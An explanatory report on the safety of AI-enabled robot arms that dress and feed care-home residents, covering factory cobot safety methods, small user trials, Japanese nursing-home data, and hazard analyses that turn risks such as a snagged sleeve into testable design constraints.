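# AI-enabled collaborative robots in care homes: design constraints, safety indicators and the case for safe use

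## What is an AI-enabled care-home cobot, and how does a care home differ from a factory?

A collaborative robot, or cobot, works in the same space as people, where contact with them is possible or even intended. Factories use cobots to hold, lift and pass parts next to human workers. Research groups are now trying the same arms on care tasks, with software that learns its movements from data. A good deal of this work is on dressing. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites US figures according to which 92% of nursing-facility residents and people in care at home need a caregiver's help to dress.

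Take a resident who sits in a chair and holds out one arm. A robot arm next to the chair grips a cardigan at the shoulder opening and draws the sleeve over the hand, past the elbow and up to the shoulder. In the system that Hao and colleagues built, five parts do this work:

- A depth camera records the scene as a cloud of points in space.
- Force sensors built into the robot arm give an estimate of how hard the gripper is pulling.
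- A learned controller takes in the points and the force and puts out the next small shift and turn of the gripper. "Learned" means that a model trained on data chooses the action, and not rules that a programmer wrote by hand.
- Low-level motor control carries the movement out. The team used impedance control, which lets the arm give way somewhat like a spring when someone pushes against it.
- A safety stop ends the movement if the person asks, or if the force passes a fixed threshold.

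Most of the difficulty comes from the sleeve. As it slides up, it hides the arm from the camera, and even a slight bend of the elbow under the cloth can snag it. Force readings help, because a snagged sleeve resists the pull. But Hao and colleagues had to estimate the force from the torque in the robot's joints, which is noisy. Their controller also produced only about one movement a second, and an elbow can bend a long way in that time.

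*Dressing in Motion* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that splits the work differently. The team trained its controller on 210 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot remotely. A faster layer, which relies on geometry rather than training, tracks how the uncovered part of the arm moves and adjusts the planned path to match more than 50 times a second. The learned controller takes no force input. Force is used only for a separate cut-off, which is set at 120 newtons, compared with the earlier team's 18.

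"AI-enabled" here means that a learned controller picks only some of the movements and works within conventional control software and fixed limits. Designers use learning because cloth can fold and stretch in more ways than anyone could write rules for.

### Robots that touch people and robots that do not

The dressing arm is a physically assistive robot, which means it helps a person by touching or moving them. Other robots of this kind feed people or transfer them from bed to chair. Dressing, feeding and transfer are activities of daily living, the basic self-care tasks that also include washing, using the toilet and moving about. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) distinguishes these robots from socially assistive robots, which help through conversation and social cues. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, a 2026 chapter by Ahmedt-Aristizabal,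 Armin and colleagues from the Australian research agency CSIRO and Queensland University of Technology, adds telepresence robots, which let a clinician or relative take part from a distance, and service robots, which deliver medication or disinfect rooms.

The distinction depends on whether the robot applies force to a resident's body. Residents stroke PARO, a robotic seal for people with dementia, but this touch doesn't count because PARO does not move anyone's arm. Most robots in care homes today do little or no physical handling of residents, so a good safety record for companion or delivery robots is weak evidence that a robot can safely help someone dress.

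Lio, a Swiss robot, shows how easily factory cobots and care-home cobots get confused. F&P Robotics mounted a six-joint cobot arm on a wheeled base, covered it in soft artificial leather and tested it in nursing homes and rehabilitation clinics. In *Co-Robots as Care Robots*, Bendel, Gasser and Siebenmann (2020) argue that cobots suit care because their makers already plan for people close by, and report no safety problems in the tests. Two of the three worked for the manufacturer. More importantly, the tests left out feeding, washing and dressing, so they are evidence only about a robot that fetches things and chats.

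The word "cobot" can be misleading. The 2025 edition of the international standard for industrial robot applications drops the term, and Packaging News' *What's in a name* quotes the reason, which is that only an application can be collaborative, not a robot. The same arm can be used behind a fence or in an open room. Manufacturing Dive gives the example of a robot with a sharp tool, which is not collaborative without further safeguards, however gentle the arm is. Both dressing teams used arms from the factory market, a Sawyer and a UR10e. Those arms may have come with safety features, but the application now also includes a cardigan, a chair and a person who may be 90 years old. "Cobot" is still a handy name for the arm, but it should not be read as a claim that the application is safe.

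### The four ways to make a factory cobot safe

EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, describes four methods for industrial cobots. A factory can use these methods singly or together. The last column of the table applies each method to the sleeve.

| Method | In a factory | In the dressing task |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored standstill | The robot stops, with its power still on, when a worker enters the shared space. It resumes when the worker leaves. | The resident is in the space throughout, so the robot never moves. |
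| Hand guiding | The robot moves only while a worker steers it with a device that has an emergency stop. | Possible, but a care worker has to steer the whole time and could probably dress the resident faster by hand. |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Sensors track the worker. The robot stops if the distance falls below a safe minimum, which can vary with its speed. | The stop triggers before the sleeve reaches the hand. |
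| Power and force limiting | Contact may happen. The robot stops, and may back off, before force or pressure passes a limit. | A limit on force can work. A stop at first touch cannot. |

(Lists differ a little. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, counts only the last three as types of collaboration in the 2025 standard.)

Keeping distance is the natural way to protect someone from a machine, but a robot cannot keep its distance from a resident it has to touch. It can still keep away from everyone else in the room, such as a visitor or a roommate with a walking frame, and it can approach the resident slowly before contact begins. Once the sleeve is on the resident's hand, an autonomous dressing robot can protect the resident only by limiting the force it applies.

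Force limiting as used in factories is also a poor fit for care homes, because it treats contact as a collision and stops the robot when it detects a touch. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021) analyses a jacket-and-gown dressing task. Its main criticism of industrial standards is that they treat contact as a hazard to avoid, although dressing requires it. The review proposes that standards instead include safe continuous contact as a performance requirement.

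A sleeve can drag on the elbow while the gripper is well clear of the skin, so the force measured at the gripper is the total pull, not the pressure at the spot that hurts. EU-OSHA wants cobot movements to be logical and predictable for the worker, so that unintended contact is rare. This is hard to achieve in a care home, because a learned controller's next movement depends on what the camera has just recorded, and some residents could not anticipate even a simple, fixed motion.

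Under EU-OSHA's rule, when a robot stops because a safety function has failed, the operator must restart it deliberately from outside the shared space. The resident cannot leave that space with one arm in a sleeve, so someone else has to come and restart the robot.

### What changes between the factory and the care home

Factory safety depends on the workers as well as the robot. EU-OSHA advises employers to check regularly whether workers at risk of collision are healthy enough for the job, to train them, and to examine their fitness again after an unintended collision. A care home cannot select its residents in this way, because they need the cobot's help for the same frailty that would keep a worker away from it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe residents with poor sight or hearing, varying degrees of cognitive decline and little experience of digital devices.

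The dressing studies do not close this gap. The 12 participants in the evaluation by Hao and colleagues were between 21 and 39 years old. In an earlier round with volunteers in their twenties, most people's arms grew tired towards the end of a session, so the team capped the number of trials in this one. An 85-year-old with a stiff shoulder will presumably tire much sooner and let the arm sink into the sleeve.

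A robot's controls also need to be within residents' reach. In one test of the robot Lio, people answered "yes" by pressing down the end of its arm. Bendel and colleagues report that wheelchair users struggled to reach it, and that one participant had to stand up, felt discomfort and stopped. The same people would have trouble using a badly placed stop button.

The rooms also differ. A factory cobot usually stays bolted to one spot, and the employer marks out the space around it and leaves enough clearance that nobody gets crushed against a wall. In care homes, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues list walkers, wheelchairs, hoists and oxygen stands in rooms and corridors, furniture that moves from week to week, strong changes of light, and evacuation rules that limit where a large machine may wait. They also note that a care home is easier than a private house because it repeats the same room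 types and has staff on site. The variety is a problem for a learned controller even when nothing gets in the robot's way, because models trained in one set of homes often fail in another. The difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used is called distribution shift.

I think consent is the biggest difference between a care home and a factory. A factory worker accepts the cobot as part of the job, after training, and can complain or leave.

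A resident with dementia may give consent one day and not remember it the next. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, who discuss consent mainly in relation to cameras and microphones, write that it is rarely a one-time event because cognition changes, staff rotate and families visit. They also warn that consent arrangements in industry are often less strict than care homes expect, so methods from factory research need clinical and ethical oversight before anyone uses them in care homes.

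When a robot touches residents, its engineers also have to account for consent. Hao and colleagues built their controller to continue through uncooperative movements, such as a person scratching an itch. That is right for someone with a tremor. However, a resident who no longer wants the cardigan may show it by pulling their arm away, and in a point cloud this can look much like scratching an itch. Participants in the study could end a trial by asking, but some residents cannot ask, and it is far from obvious that a camera and a force sensor can distinguish a refusal from other uncooperative movements.

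The last difference is in technical help. A factory can decide in advance who will program, operate and maintain a cobot. Care homes have some access to maintenance and IT teams, and trained care workers can reset a device, but the people on duty change from shift to shift and have other work to do. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues conclude that recovery from a fault should not require technical expertise. A technician accompanied the robot in the Lio tests, so recovery without expert help was not tested. Nobody pressed the emergency button under those conditions, but this is little evidence of what would happen on a busy morning shift without a technician.

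### Five safety terms, applied to the sleeve

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary from the University of York, defines a hazard as a condition that can develop into an accident through normal events and actions, so a hazard can exist even when no equipment has failed. Lesage, in *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, gives a factory example in which the cobot grabs a part before the worker has let go. When a cobot dresses a care-home resident, one hazard is a caught sleeve under tension, which can occur if the resident bends an elbow, the cloth hides it, and the robot arm keeps pulling.

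Risk is the severity of the harm multiplied by its probability. If the sleeve snags once in 50 dressings for everybody, the risk is still higher for a resident with fragile skin and a stiff shoulder than for a 25-year-old volunteer, because the same pull does more damage.

A design constraint is a testable limit on what the robot may do or be. Engineers derive each one from a hazard. For the snagged sleeve, the constraint could be that the pull on the sleeve must stay below a stated force, whatever movement the learned controller outputs. An engineer can check this with a dummy arm bent at the elbow.

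A safety indicator is a quantity that staff measure, or take from the robot's logs, while the robot is in use to check whether a safety claim still holds. One candidate is the number of times per hundred dressings that the robot's pull on a garment comes close to the force limit. If that number rises when residents change into thicker winter cardigans, the claim that snags are rare no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

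A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. For the dressing arm, the claim might cover dressing a seated resident in a loose cardigan, in the resident's own room and with a care worker present, if the resident can hold out an arm and say "stop". These limits are the operating conditions. The evidence would be tests on the dummy arm, supervised trials with residents and the indicator counts. The safety case would no longer cover a resident who loses the ability to say "stop", even if the robot and cardigan are unchanged.

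## What has happened where robots have been used in care homes?

Supervised trials with residents are the hardest part of such a safety case to obtain. The robots commonly used in care homes are simple devices. Robots with machine-learned components have mostly worked with a few people at a time, with researchers in the room. The most informative trials of feeding robots took place in private homes and on a university campus, not in care homes.

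### The physical tasks robots do today

Japan has the most detailed figures, although they date from 2017. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, analysed a national survey in which 26% of 857 nursing homes had at least one robot, up from 17.6% of homes a year earlier. There were four main kinds:

- Monitoring systems (14.9% of homes) alert staff when a resident has left the bed, fallen or needs help.
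- Transfer aids (7.7%) help to move a resident, for example from bed to wheelchair.
- Mobility robots (5.3%) help residents to move about, use the toilet and bathe.
- Communication robots (2.8%) offer comfort and company.

More than half of the homes with transfer aids had wearable ones. The care worker wears the device and still does the lifting, so it supports the worker's body rather than the resident's. Only 3.3% of homes had a non-wearable transfer aid. Even if none of these homes also had a mobility robot, fewer than one home in ten had a machine that physically supported residents.

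Eggleston and colleagues describe care robots as now relatively common in Japan but still rare in most other countries. They also point out that the robots of 2017 were single-task devices that predated the current wave of AI. Outcomes in the homes that used them, good or bad, therefore provide little evidence about robots with learned controllers.

Keely, Franco and colleagues (2025), in *Kiri-Spoon*, name two feeding robots still on sale, Obi and Neater Eater, and say that neither is widely used. Obi is a small table-top arm with four bowls. The user presses one switch to choose a bowl and another to get a spoonful, and the arm follows the same programmed path each time. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, give prices of $8,625 for Obi and $6,500 for Neater Eater. They suspect that rival products disappeared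 because their fixed movements dropped food, missed it, or made people strain their necks to reach the spoon.

More ambitious robots have been less successful. Bendel and colleagues reported in 2020 that the Japanese institute Riken had stopped developing Robear, its robot for lifting patients, at least for the time being. The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA had removed the arms from some of its Care-O-bots and moved the robots to shopping centres.

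The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) covers a forum in South Korea in October 2026, where researchers presented a survey of 115 nursing-home workers. The workers rated moving and transferring residents as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 points out of 100, and wanted AI robots for this more than for any other task. A health ministry official said the government would move step by step from smart-home and smart-facility pilots to supplying AI care robots, so the wider supply of these robots in South Korea is still a plan.

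Tamon Miyake of Waseda University in Japan told the same forum about humanoid robots that change a person's posture and help with dressing. The newspaper presents this as research and mentions no care-home residents, so for now it belongs with the laboratory dressing trials. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes humanoids as far from useful in most homes and as a danger to people with limited mobility if the robot trips and falls. The robot in the story has wheels and works in a flat in New Hampshire, where it reminds a man with dementia to eat and drink and shows him exercise videos but provides no physical care.

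### What the trials with users found

The tests of Lio, the Swiss robot with a padded arm, took place in care facilities. In the first round, 18 people in two Swiss homes for older people carried out set tasks with the robot in a common room. In one task, they taught it to recognise an object, put the object on the floor and told the robot to pick it up. A technician sat behind them and steered the robot whenever it had to drive. In the second round, in 2019, eight people took part at a retirement home in Berlin and a Swiss rehabilitation clinic, and an employee of the manufacturer started the robot's functions.

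Lio can carry at most 3 kilograms, so it cannot move residents. In Berlin it delivered snacks successfully. Users press the end of its arm to answer "yes", and this is normally the robot's highest point. When the robot lowered the end of its arm during one task, a participant pressed the joint that was now highest, and the robot did not register the answer. This mistake is harmless for a yes-or-no question, but a resident could also make it with a stop command.

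Keely and colleagues had a robot feed residents of The Virginia Home, a care facility for adults with physical disabilities. The team visited twice, and four residents took part each time, three of them in both sessions. All were men, around 40 on average, who depend on a caregiver every day to eat.

The team fitted an Obi feeding robot with a new spoon, a soft plastic sheet with cuts in it that curls around the food while the arm moves and flattens again in front of the mouth. At the first session, residents found the rigid metal hoop around the sheet uncomfortable, so the team replaced it with a flexible one. At the second, each resident tried cereal, macaroni cheese and canned oranges, with four scoops of each food from each spoon. Both spoons picked up cereal every time, and the new one did slightly better with the other two foods. Half of the residents preferred the new spoon.

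These sessions show that residents can eat from a robot in a care facility while the home's lead occupational therapist watches. They are weak evidence for an AI-enabled robot, because the Obi followed fixed paths and each person took 24 scoops in the main comparison. Everyone could also work a switch and explain what felt wrong, which many older residents cannot do.

#### A feeding robot outside the laboratory

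Nanavati and colleagues tested a feeding robot that relies more on machine learning. The user taps a piece of food in a camera image on a phone or tablet. One learned model outlines the piece, and another chooses among seven ways of skewering it. The robot then locates the user's face with a camera and brings the fork to their mouth. The user can pause the robot at any time or steer it by hand.

Five people with motor impairments, aged 42 to 62, each ate one meal with the robot in an office or conference room. A sixth, a co-author of the study who has quadriplegia, ate in the cafeteria. One researcher ate with the participant, a second took notes and a third watched the software, ready to shut it down.

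| Person | Bites eaten | Median time per bite (min:sec) | Successful pick-ups | Problems the user solved | Times researchers stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2:26 | 79% | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 1:10 | 65% | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 31 | 1:00 | 69% | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 30 | 1:10 | 88% | 22 | 3 |
| 5 | 23 | 1:15 | 79% | 5 | 1 |
| Co-author | 14 | 1:41 | 78% | 3 | 2 |

(Person 1 used a slower version of the robot, and frequent pop-ups on the screen got in person 4's way.)

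Once the fork held food, the robot nearly always stopped where the person could eat it. Four of the five participants and the co-author were confident that they would stay safe. But the meals were slow compared with the 18 to 30 seconds per bite that people without disabilities take. Researchers also stepped in 24 times over six meals to move the plate, straighten the fork in the gripper or restart code. At that rate, ten such robots in a care-home dining room would need about 40 interventions per sitting. A later version may need far fewer, but somebody on the shift has to be free to step in.

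The team then took the robot to the co-author's private home for five days, where he ate ten meals with it. Researchers set it up each time, cut the food and monitored the software. The robot brought at least 80% of the bites to his mouth on its own in six of the ten meals, and picked up at least 80% on its own in five. He steered it himself for the rest.

Most problems came from ordinary features of the home. Light reflecting off the user's forehead made the robot detect faces that weren't there, until a caregiver put a cap on him. In some light, he did not want the robot to approach by itself because he feared an eye injury. The camera mount was also damaged in transit, and the small shift put the fork off-centre, so food rolled away.

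He was very good at working around these problems. For example, he found a resting position for the arm from which a single button press would bring the fork to his mouth. He had also helped design the system, which the team acknowledges may bias the results. A resident with dementia would be unlikely to invent such a workaround, and in a care home the task would fall to staff.

An occupational therapist judged that the robot raised one man's independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning a caregiver stands by to help now and then. One caregiver did the laundry while he ate. Another said that when he was in a rush there was no time to set up the robot, so they fed him by hand.

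Other feeding trials have been similar in size. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) tested a more adaptable feeding robot with two people in private homes. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a system that uses wearable sensors to estimate when the user is ready for the next bite. Its final test also involved two people in their own homes, with six bites per session. Both had used the FEAST robot before, so trials with real users partly rely on the same few volunteers. In October 2026, according to The Korea Daily, Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee of Cornell University presented a month-long deployment of a feeding robot in a home, much longer than the five days above.

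*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) reports that real-world feeding trials have had positive results for safety and comfort, but that cost, complexity and limited adaptability remain barriers. This summary seems fair for adults who can direct the robot. The paper also mentions 11 older adults who controlled an Obi feeding robot through a speech interface built on a large language model.

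### Do robots help the homes that buy them?

*Will Robots be Helpful for Ageing Well?*, a late-2026 report from Canada's National Institute on Ageing, covers the potential benefits of robots across care settings, as well as their risks and ethical problems. The largest data sets on actual benefits are Japanese, and they concern whole nursing homes rather than individual users.

In the 2017 survey, nursing homes that bought robots were already somewhat larger and more often had a human resources manager, so a plain comparison with other homes would mix the effect of the robots with the effect of these differences. To separate the two, Eggleston and colleagues used the number of robots each Japanese prefecture planned to subsidise, which ranged from none to more than one per nursing home, as an instrumental variable. If those plans affect staffing only by leading homes to buy robots, then the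 robots cause any staffing differences that follow the planned subsidies.

With this method, having a robot was associated with 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and 26% more staff overall. The increase was entirely in "non-regular" staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about 12 per home. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to call staff retention a problem.

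The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The average home employed 80 people, so 26% more is about 20 extra staff, and a home counted as a robot user even if it had only one robot of any kind. The subsidies typically paid half the price, up to about $1,000 per robot. It is hard to see how one subsidised bed monitor would lead to 20 new jobs. A simple comparison found only 3% to 8% more staff in homes with robots. The team attributes this smaller difference to local hiring problems, which push homes to use robots and also keep their staff numbers down.

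An earlier version of the analysis, presented at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found little effect on overall staffing but higher turnover among regular care workers. Both versions show a shift towards non-regular staff, and neither suggests that robots led homes to cut their staff.

In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) followed homes over time and found that robot use was associated with less use of restraints and fewer pressure ulcers, which are wounds from lying or sitting too long in one position. They also found that care workers shifted their effort towards tasks that need a human touch. These results may have little to do with robots that handle people. For example, a monitor that reports when someone gets out of bed could plausibly reduce the use of restraints without touching anyone.

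#### Why an ethnographer saw something else

The anthropologist James Wright spent months in a Japanese care home that was trying out robots. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), he describes how the robots added work because staff had to fetch them, set them up and monitor them. Caregivers soon stopped using a lifting machine called Hug, largely because wheeling it from room to room took too long. A review that Eggleston and colleagues cite similarly found that nursing staff agree robots should reduce their workload, but that this has not happened yet.

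The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the survey counted employees, not hours or effort. If robots create extra work and the home hires part-time staff to do it, the economists will find more jobs even though the ethnographer finds busier shifts. The 2017 data don't include hours worked, so they can't rule this out.

The robots also differed. The survey covers all kinds of robot, and the most common was a monitor that stays in place once installed. Wright watched staff use machines that they had to bring to a resident and operate. His case is the closer match for physical care, although it covers only one home.

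The retention result also rests on managers' opinions. In a separate 2020 survey by Eggleston's team, more than 85% of over 700 facility managers agreed that transfer robots reduce workers' physical burden. They may well be right, but managers who aren't on the floor in the early morning are less likely to notice that a device takes five minutes to fetch or that staff have stopped using it.

The extra work of using a dressing or feeding robot also affects safety, because staff who are short of time may skip positioning the stop button or leave the room when the safety case depends on their staying.

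### Few recorded injuries, and few chances to record one

No injuries were reported in the Lio tests, the Virginia Home sessions or the feeding trials by Nanavati and colleagues, but the robots were used very little. The feeding robot served sixteen meals, eleven of them to the same man. Even if it injured someone in 17% of meals, there would be a one-in-20 chance of seeing no injuries in sixteen meals. Researchers also stood by throughout and stepped in when something went wrong, so these results cover only supervised use.

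The clearest warning comes from the Japanese data, in which homes with mobility robots had more falls, according to a brief by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston on the published version of their study. They suggest that problems can arise when vulnerable residents use new technology to become more mobile. This association does not show that a robot caused any particular fall. Homes may buy mobility robots because they have many residents who are unsteady but want to walk. Some extra falls may also happen because the robots let people move who would otherwise stay in a chair. A trial with a dozen users could not have shown this pattern, which took data on many homes to find.

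Reports of injuries tend to go to different places depending on the product and who gets hurt. If a feeding robot counts as a medical device, an injury to its user is normally reported to the medical-device regulator. A care worker's crushed finger is a workplace accident. A resident's fall goes into the care home's own incident records, and perhaps to the care inspectorate. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*, which is about assistive robots in private homes, calls for a national UK system to track safety problems over time. This suggests that the existing channels do not provide one.

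Even a conscientious home will miss some cases. If a resident with dementia has a bruise on the arm and nobody saw how it happened, the cause could be a robot, a hoist or a bed rail, and the incident form may not record that a robot was involved. If a care worker frees a snagged sleeve in time, there is no injury to report. Incident forms also do not record how many dressings or meals took place, and a count of injuries means little without that number.

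## How are hazards turned into design constraints?

Injury records from care homes are too limited to base a design on, so engineers have to work out beforehand how a robot could hurt someone. They do this with a hazard analysis, which starts with a description of the task and ends with testable limits.

### The steps of a hazard analysis

Take the moment when a dressing robot asks the resident whether it may begin.

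1. Describe the task. The analysts draw a flow chart of every action and decision, such as "ask for consent", "grasp the cardigan" and "draw the sleeve over the hand".
2. Find what can go wrong. They apply a set of guide words to each box in the chart. A method called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) uses five: omission, commission, early, late and value. "Commission" means that something happens when it should not. Here, the robot starts although nobody said yes.
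3. Trace the causes. The speech software may have picked up a "yes" from the television.
4. Rate the risk. A tug on an arm that isn't ready could strain a shoulder, and a television may well be on during dressing.
5. Write a constraint. "The robot must not move the garment until both the resident and the care worker have agreed."
6. Say how to test it. Engineers could play 300 clips of television speech in the room while nobody agrees, and check that the robot never moves. If it passes all 300, they can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1% of similar clips.

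A constraint can usually be met in more than one way, and safety engineers prefer some remedies to others. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) follows the order used in robot safety standards. One of its examples is a wheeled robot near a care-home staircase. Safer design comes first, such as a gate at the top of the stairs or a building without stairs. Protective functions come next, such as a floor-facing sensor that triggers a stop. Instructions come last, such as telling users that the robot cannot climb stairs.

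Physical safeguards such as gates come before instructions because a gate still works when the robot's software has crashed, while an instruction works only if somebody remembers it. In a care home, that person may be an agency worker on a first shift or a resident with dementia.

### Hazards from outside the planned task

A flow chart contains only the steps that somebody planned. When Dogramadzi and colleagues applied guide words to one for a robot waiter, they produced a long list of internal errors, but the only people and objects on it were those involved in serving drinks. They suspected that coping with everything outside this task, which they called the robot's "mission", might make up most of what an autonomous robot has to do.

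In environmental survey hazard analysis (ESHA), analysts survey the place where the robot will work instead of its task. They sort what they find into fixed features such as floors and lighting, objects, and "agents", meaning people, animals and machines that move with a purpose. For each entry, they record how the robot might have to interact with it, how that could go wrong, what harm would follow and what would prevent it.

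One trial concerned a robot that guides care-home residents to a destination while they rest a hand on it. A master's student brainstormed a list of things the robot might encounter, including polished floors, spilt water, walking sticks, pets, cleaners, people on stretchers and children who play with it. The student did not survey a care home, and Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that a commercial product would need a proper survey.

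CHIRON is a ceiling-mounted prototype robot that supports frail older people. According to the University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare*, its team held workshops with hospital and residential care providers and combined the results with ESHA to write the robot's requirements.

For the dressing arm, a second resident who walks in is an agent who might take hold of the sleeve, lean on the robot for balance or stand where its elbow swings out. One possible constraint is that no moving part may come within half a metre of anyone except the resident being dressed and the care worker. To test it, someone with a walking frame could enter from every side, including from behind the camera.

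The survey's hazard list can also show what the training data for the robot's learned components must contain. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, point out that if the training examples systematically leave something out, the trained system will probably have the same gap. For example, if no recording shows a second person's hand on the sleeve, the controller shouldn't be expected to handle that situation.

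### Actions that are unsafe although nothing is broken

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps.

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss if other conditions are bad enough. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. In the dressing task, the care worker commands the robot, the learned controller commands the arm, and the resident influences both by speaking or moving.

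In the third step, the analysts examine every command in four ways, which *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out as a grid. The table applies this grid to two commands a dressing robot needs.

| The command is... | "Pull the sleeve" | "Slacken the sleeve" |
|---|---|---|
| withheld | The resident sits with one arm trapped in a half-drawn sleeve. | The elbow has caught and the sleeve stays tight. |
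| given | The robot pulls while the resident is drawing the arm back. | The resident is leaning against the sleeve and lurches. |
| mistimed | The pull starts before the hand is in the cuff. | The sleeve loosens after the shoulder has already twisted. |
| too short or too long | The pull continues after the sleeve has reached the shoulder. | The sleeve tightens again before the elbow is free. |

The last step is to ask why each of these could happen. Suppose the robot pulls while the resident is drawing the arm back. The camera and force sensor are both working, but cloth hides the elbow and the force is still below the alarm level. The controller acts as it learned to from people who held still. An analyst who looked only for parts that might break would miss this case.

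The analysts write a constraint by restating the hazard as a condition that must not occur. "The sleeve is tight and the arm cannot follow it" becomes "the sleeve must not be tight when the arm cannot follow it". They can add another constraint for when prevention fails, requiring the robot to detect the hazard and relieve the tension before it causes injury. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this stage, because the team might then overlook a better one.

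### What two published analyses found

Two safety analyses of two-armed assistive robots used SHARD for the robot's errors and STPA for people's errors. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance, Caleb-Solly and Dogramadzi) analysed a robot that helps people dress. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analysed MammoBot, a prototype that holds up patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray, because staff cannot do so themselves without being exposed to radiation.

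| | Dressing robot (2021) | MammoBot (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot errors (SHARD) | 105 | 77, of which 33 rated high |
| User errors (STPA) | 41 | 35 at particular steps, plus 7 general ones |
| Who did the analysis | One researcher identified the hazards and another judged the methods | Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and lawyers |
| Result | Design recommendations | 19 requirements tightened and 8 added |

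The totals are a poor measure of how dangerous either robot is. The dressing team applied five guide words to each of about 20 steps, which gives roughly 100 entries for any task with that many steps. A flow chart with more steps would have produced more entries.

The kinds of hazard are more informative. In the dressing task, the medium and high risks from users fell into three groups:

- collisions, rubbing or pulling when the person loses balance or gets tangled in the garment
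- the person or someone else blocking the robot's path or its view
- sudden movements, distraction, confusion and changes of mind

In the mammography study, many hazards came from timing and misunderstanding rather than broken parts. For example, a radiographer might approve a posture before the patient was steady, or a patient might move before the robot's arms had withdrawn.

Their tables also include 14 entries for something happening late, and ten of these are rated only as an annoyance. The two rated high are the robot detecting a fault late and processing a stop request late. A care robot can therefore be slow at nearly everything except detecting faults and processing stop requests.

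Several of the resulting requirements would suit a dressing robot with little change:

- A stop request must work across the whole system, through a channel that does not depend on the screen.
- After an interruption or unexpected movement, the robot must check the person's posture and readiness again before it moves.
- No single user action may start a movement.
- After a fault, the arms must go to a preset posture with low force and low stiffness before anyone steps in.

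Some of the design constraints cannot yet be tested. One requires a "minimum stabilisation period" after a change of posture but does not specify its length, so no robot could be shown to violate it. Stefanakos and colleagues describe their results as inputs to later testing because they worked from a model of the procedure rather than a robot in clinical use.

#### What the analyses leave out

The dressing team considered how a relative or pet might distract the user or get in the way, but not how the robot might injure that relative or pet. ESHA would help identify that hazard. The team's flow chart also assumed that the user follows the planned sequence, and the team concluded that its methods could miss timing problems between person and robot.

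The severity scale needs adjusting for care homes. It rates bruises and abrasions as medium, a "minor injury risk", but for a resident with very thin skin, an abrasion can mean an open wound and may belong one level higher.

Repeated use is another gap. A MammoBot patient uses the robot once every three years, while a care-home resident could use a dressing robot every morning. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues suggest a new guide word, "periodically", for harms that build up. Their example is a person becoming dependent on help because it comes so often.

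Neither team used STPA on the robot's own commands, which is a serious omission for a robot with a learned controller. SHARD's guide word "value" covers a wrong output but does not prompt analysts to consider the model's confidence in it. Chambers (2025), in a presentation for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, proposes extra guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". "Overconfidence" would lead an analyst to ask what the robot does if the model has high confidence that the arm is straight when the hidden elbow is bent. The proposal is early and not official guidance, but adding these three words to a worksheet would take little effort.

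### One hazard worked through: the sleeve snags and the resident pulls away

A robot is pulling on a seated resident's sleeve when the sleeve snags on the resident's bent elbow. This hurts, so the resident pulls the arm away while the robot is still pulling the other way. The losses to prevent are a skin tear, a strained shoulder and a bad fright.

Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, provide initial values for force limits. They built on the dressing assessment with 28 trials in which an occupational therapist dressed seven healthy people who imitated the stiff postures of stroke patients. From these trials they set three bands for pulling force: normal up to 15 newtons, a possible snag from 15 to 35, and hazardous above 35. These values are only placeholders here because healthy volunteers may tolerate more force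 than residents can.

The next question is how fast the robot has to react. A caught sleeve behaves roughly like a spring, so the pull grows with the distance between the gripper and the snag:

time available = (upper limit − warning level) ÷ (stiffness × speed at which the gripper and the arm move apart)

Suppose the pull on the cardigan rises by 4 newtons for each centimetre it stretches, the robot moves at 5 centimetres a second and the resident pulls away at 20. They move apart at 25 centimetres a second, so the pull rises by 100 newtons a second and goes from 15 to 35 newtons in 0.2 seconds. If the resident kept still, the same rise would take 1 second.

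This simple calculation has several consequences for the design:

- The learned controller cannot provide the protection if it produces only about one movement a second, as the one built by Hao and colleagues did. Something faster has to monitor the force.
- Slowing the robot down helps mainly when the resident keeps still. Halving its speed doubles the time available in that case, but adds only about 0.02 seconds when the resident pulls away.
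- Stopping is not enough. If the gripper freezes, the resident's own movement still adds 80 newtons a second, so the robot has to give way.
- The speed limit can apply only to pulling. A general cap of 5 centimetres a second would prevent the gripper from following an arm that moves away at 20.

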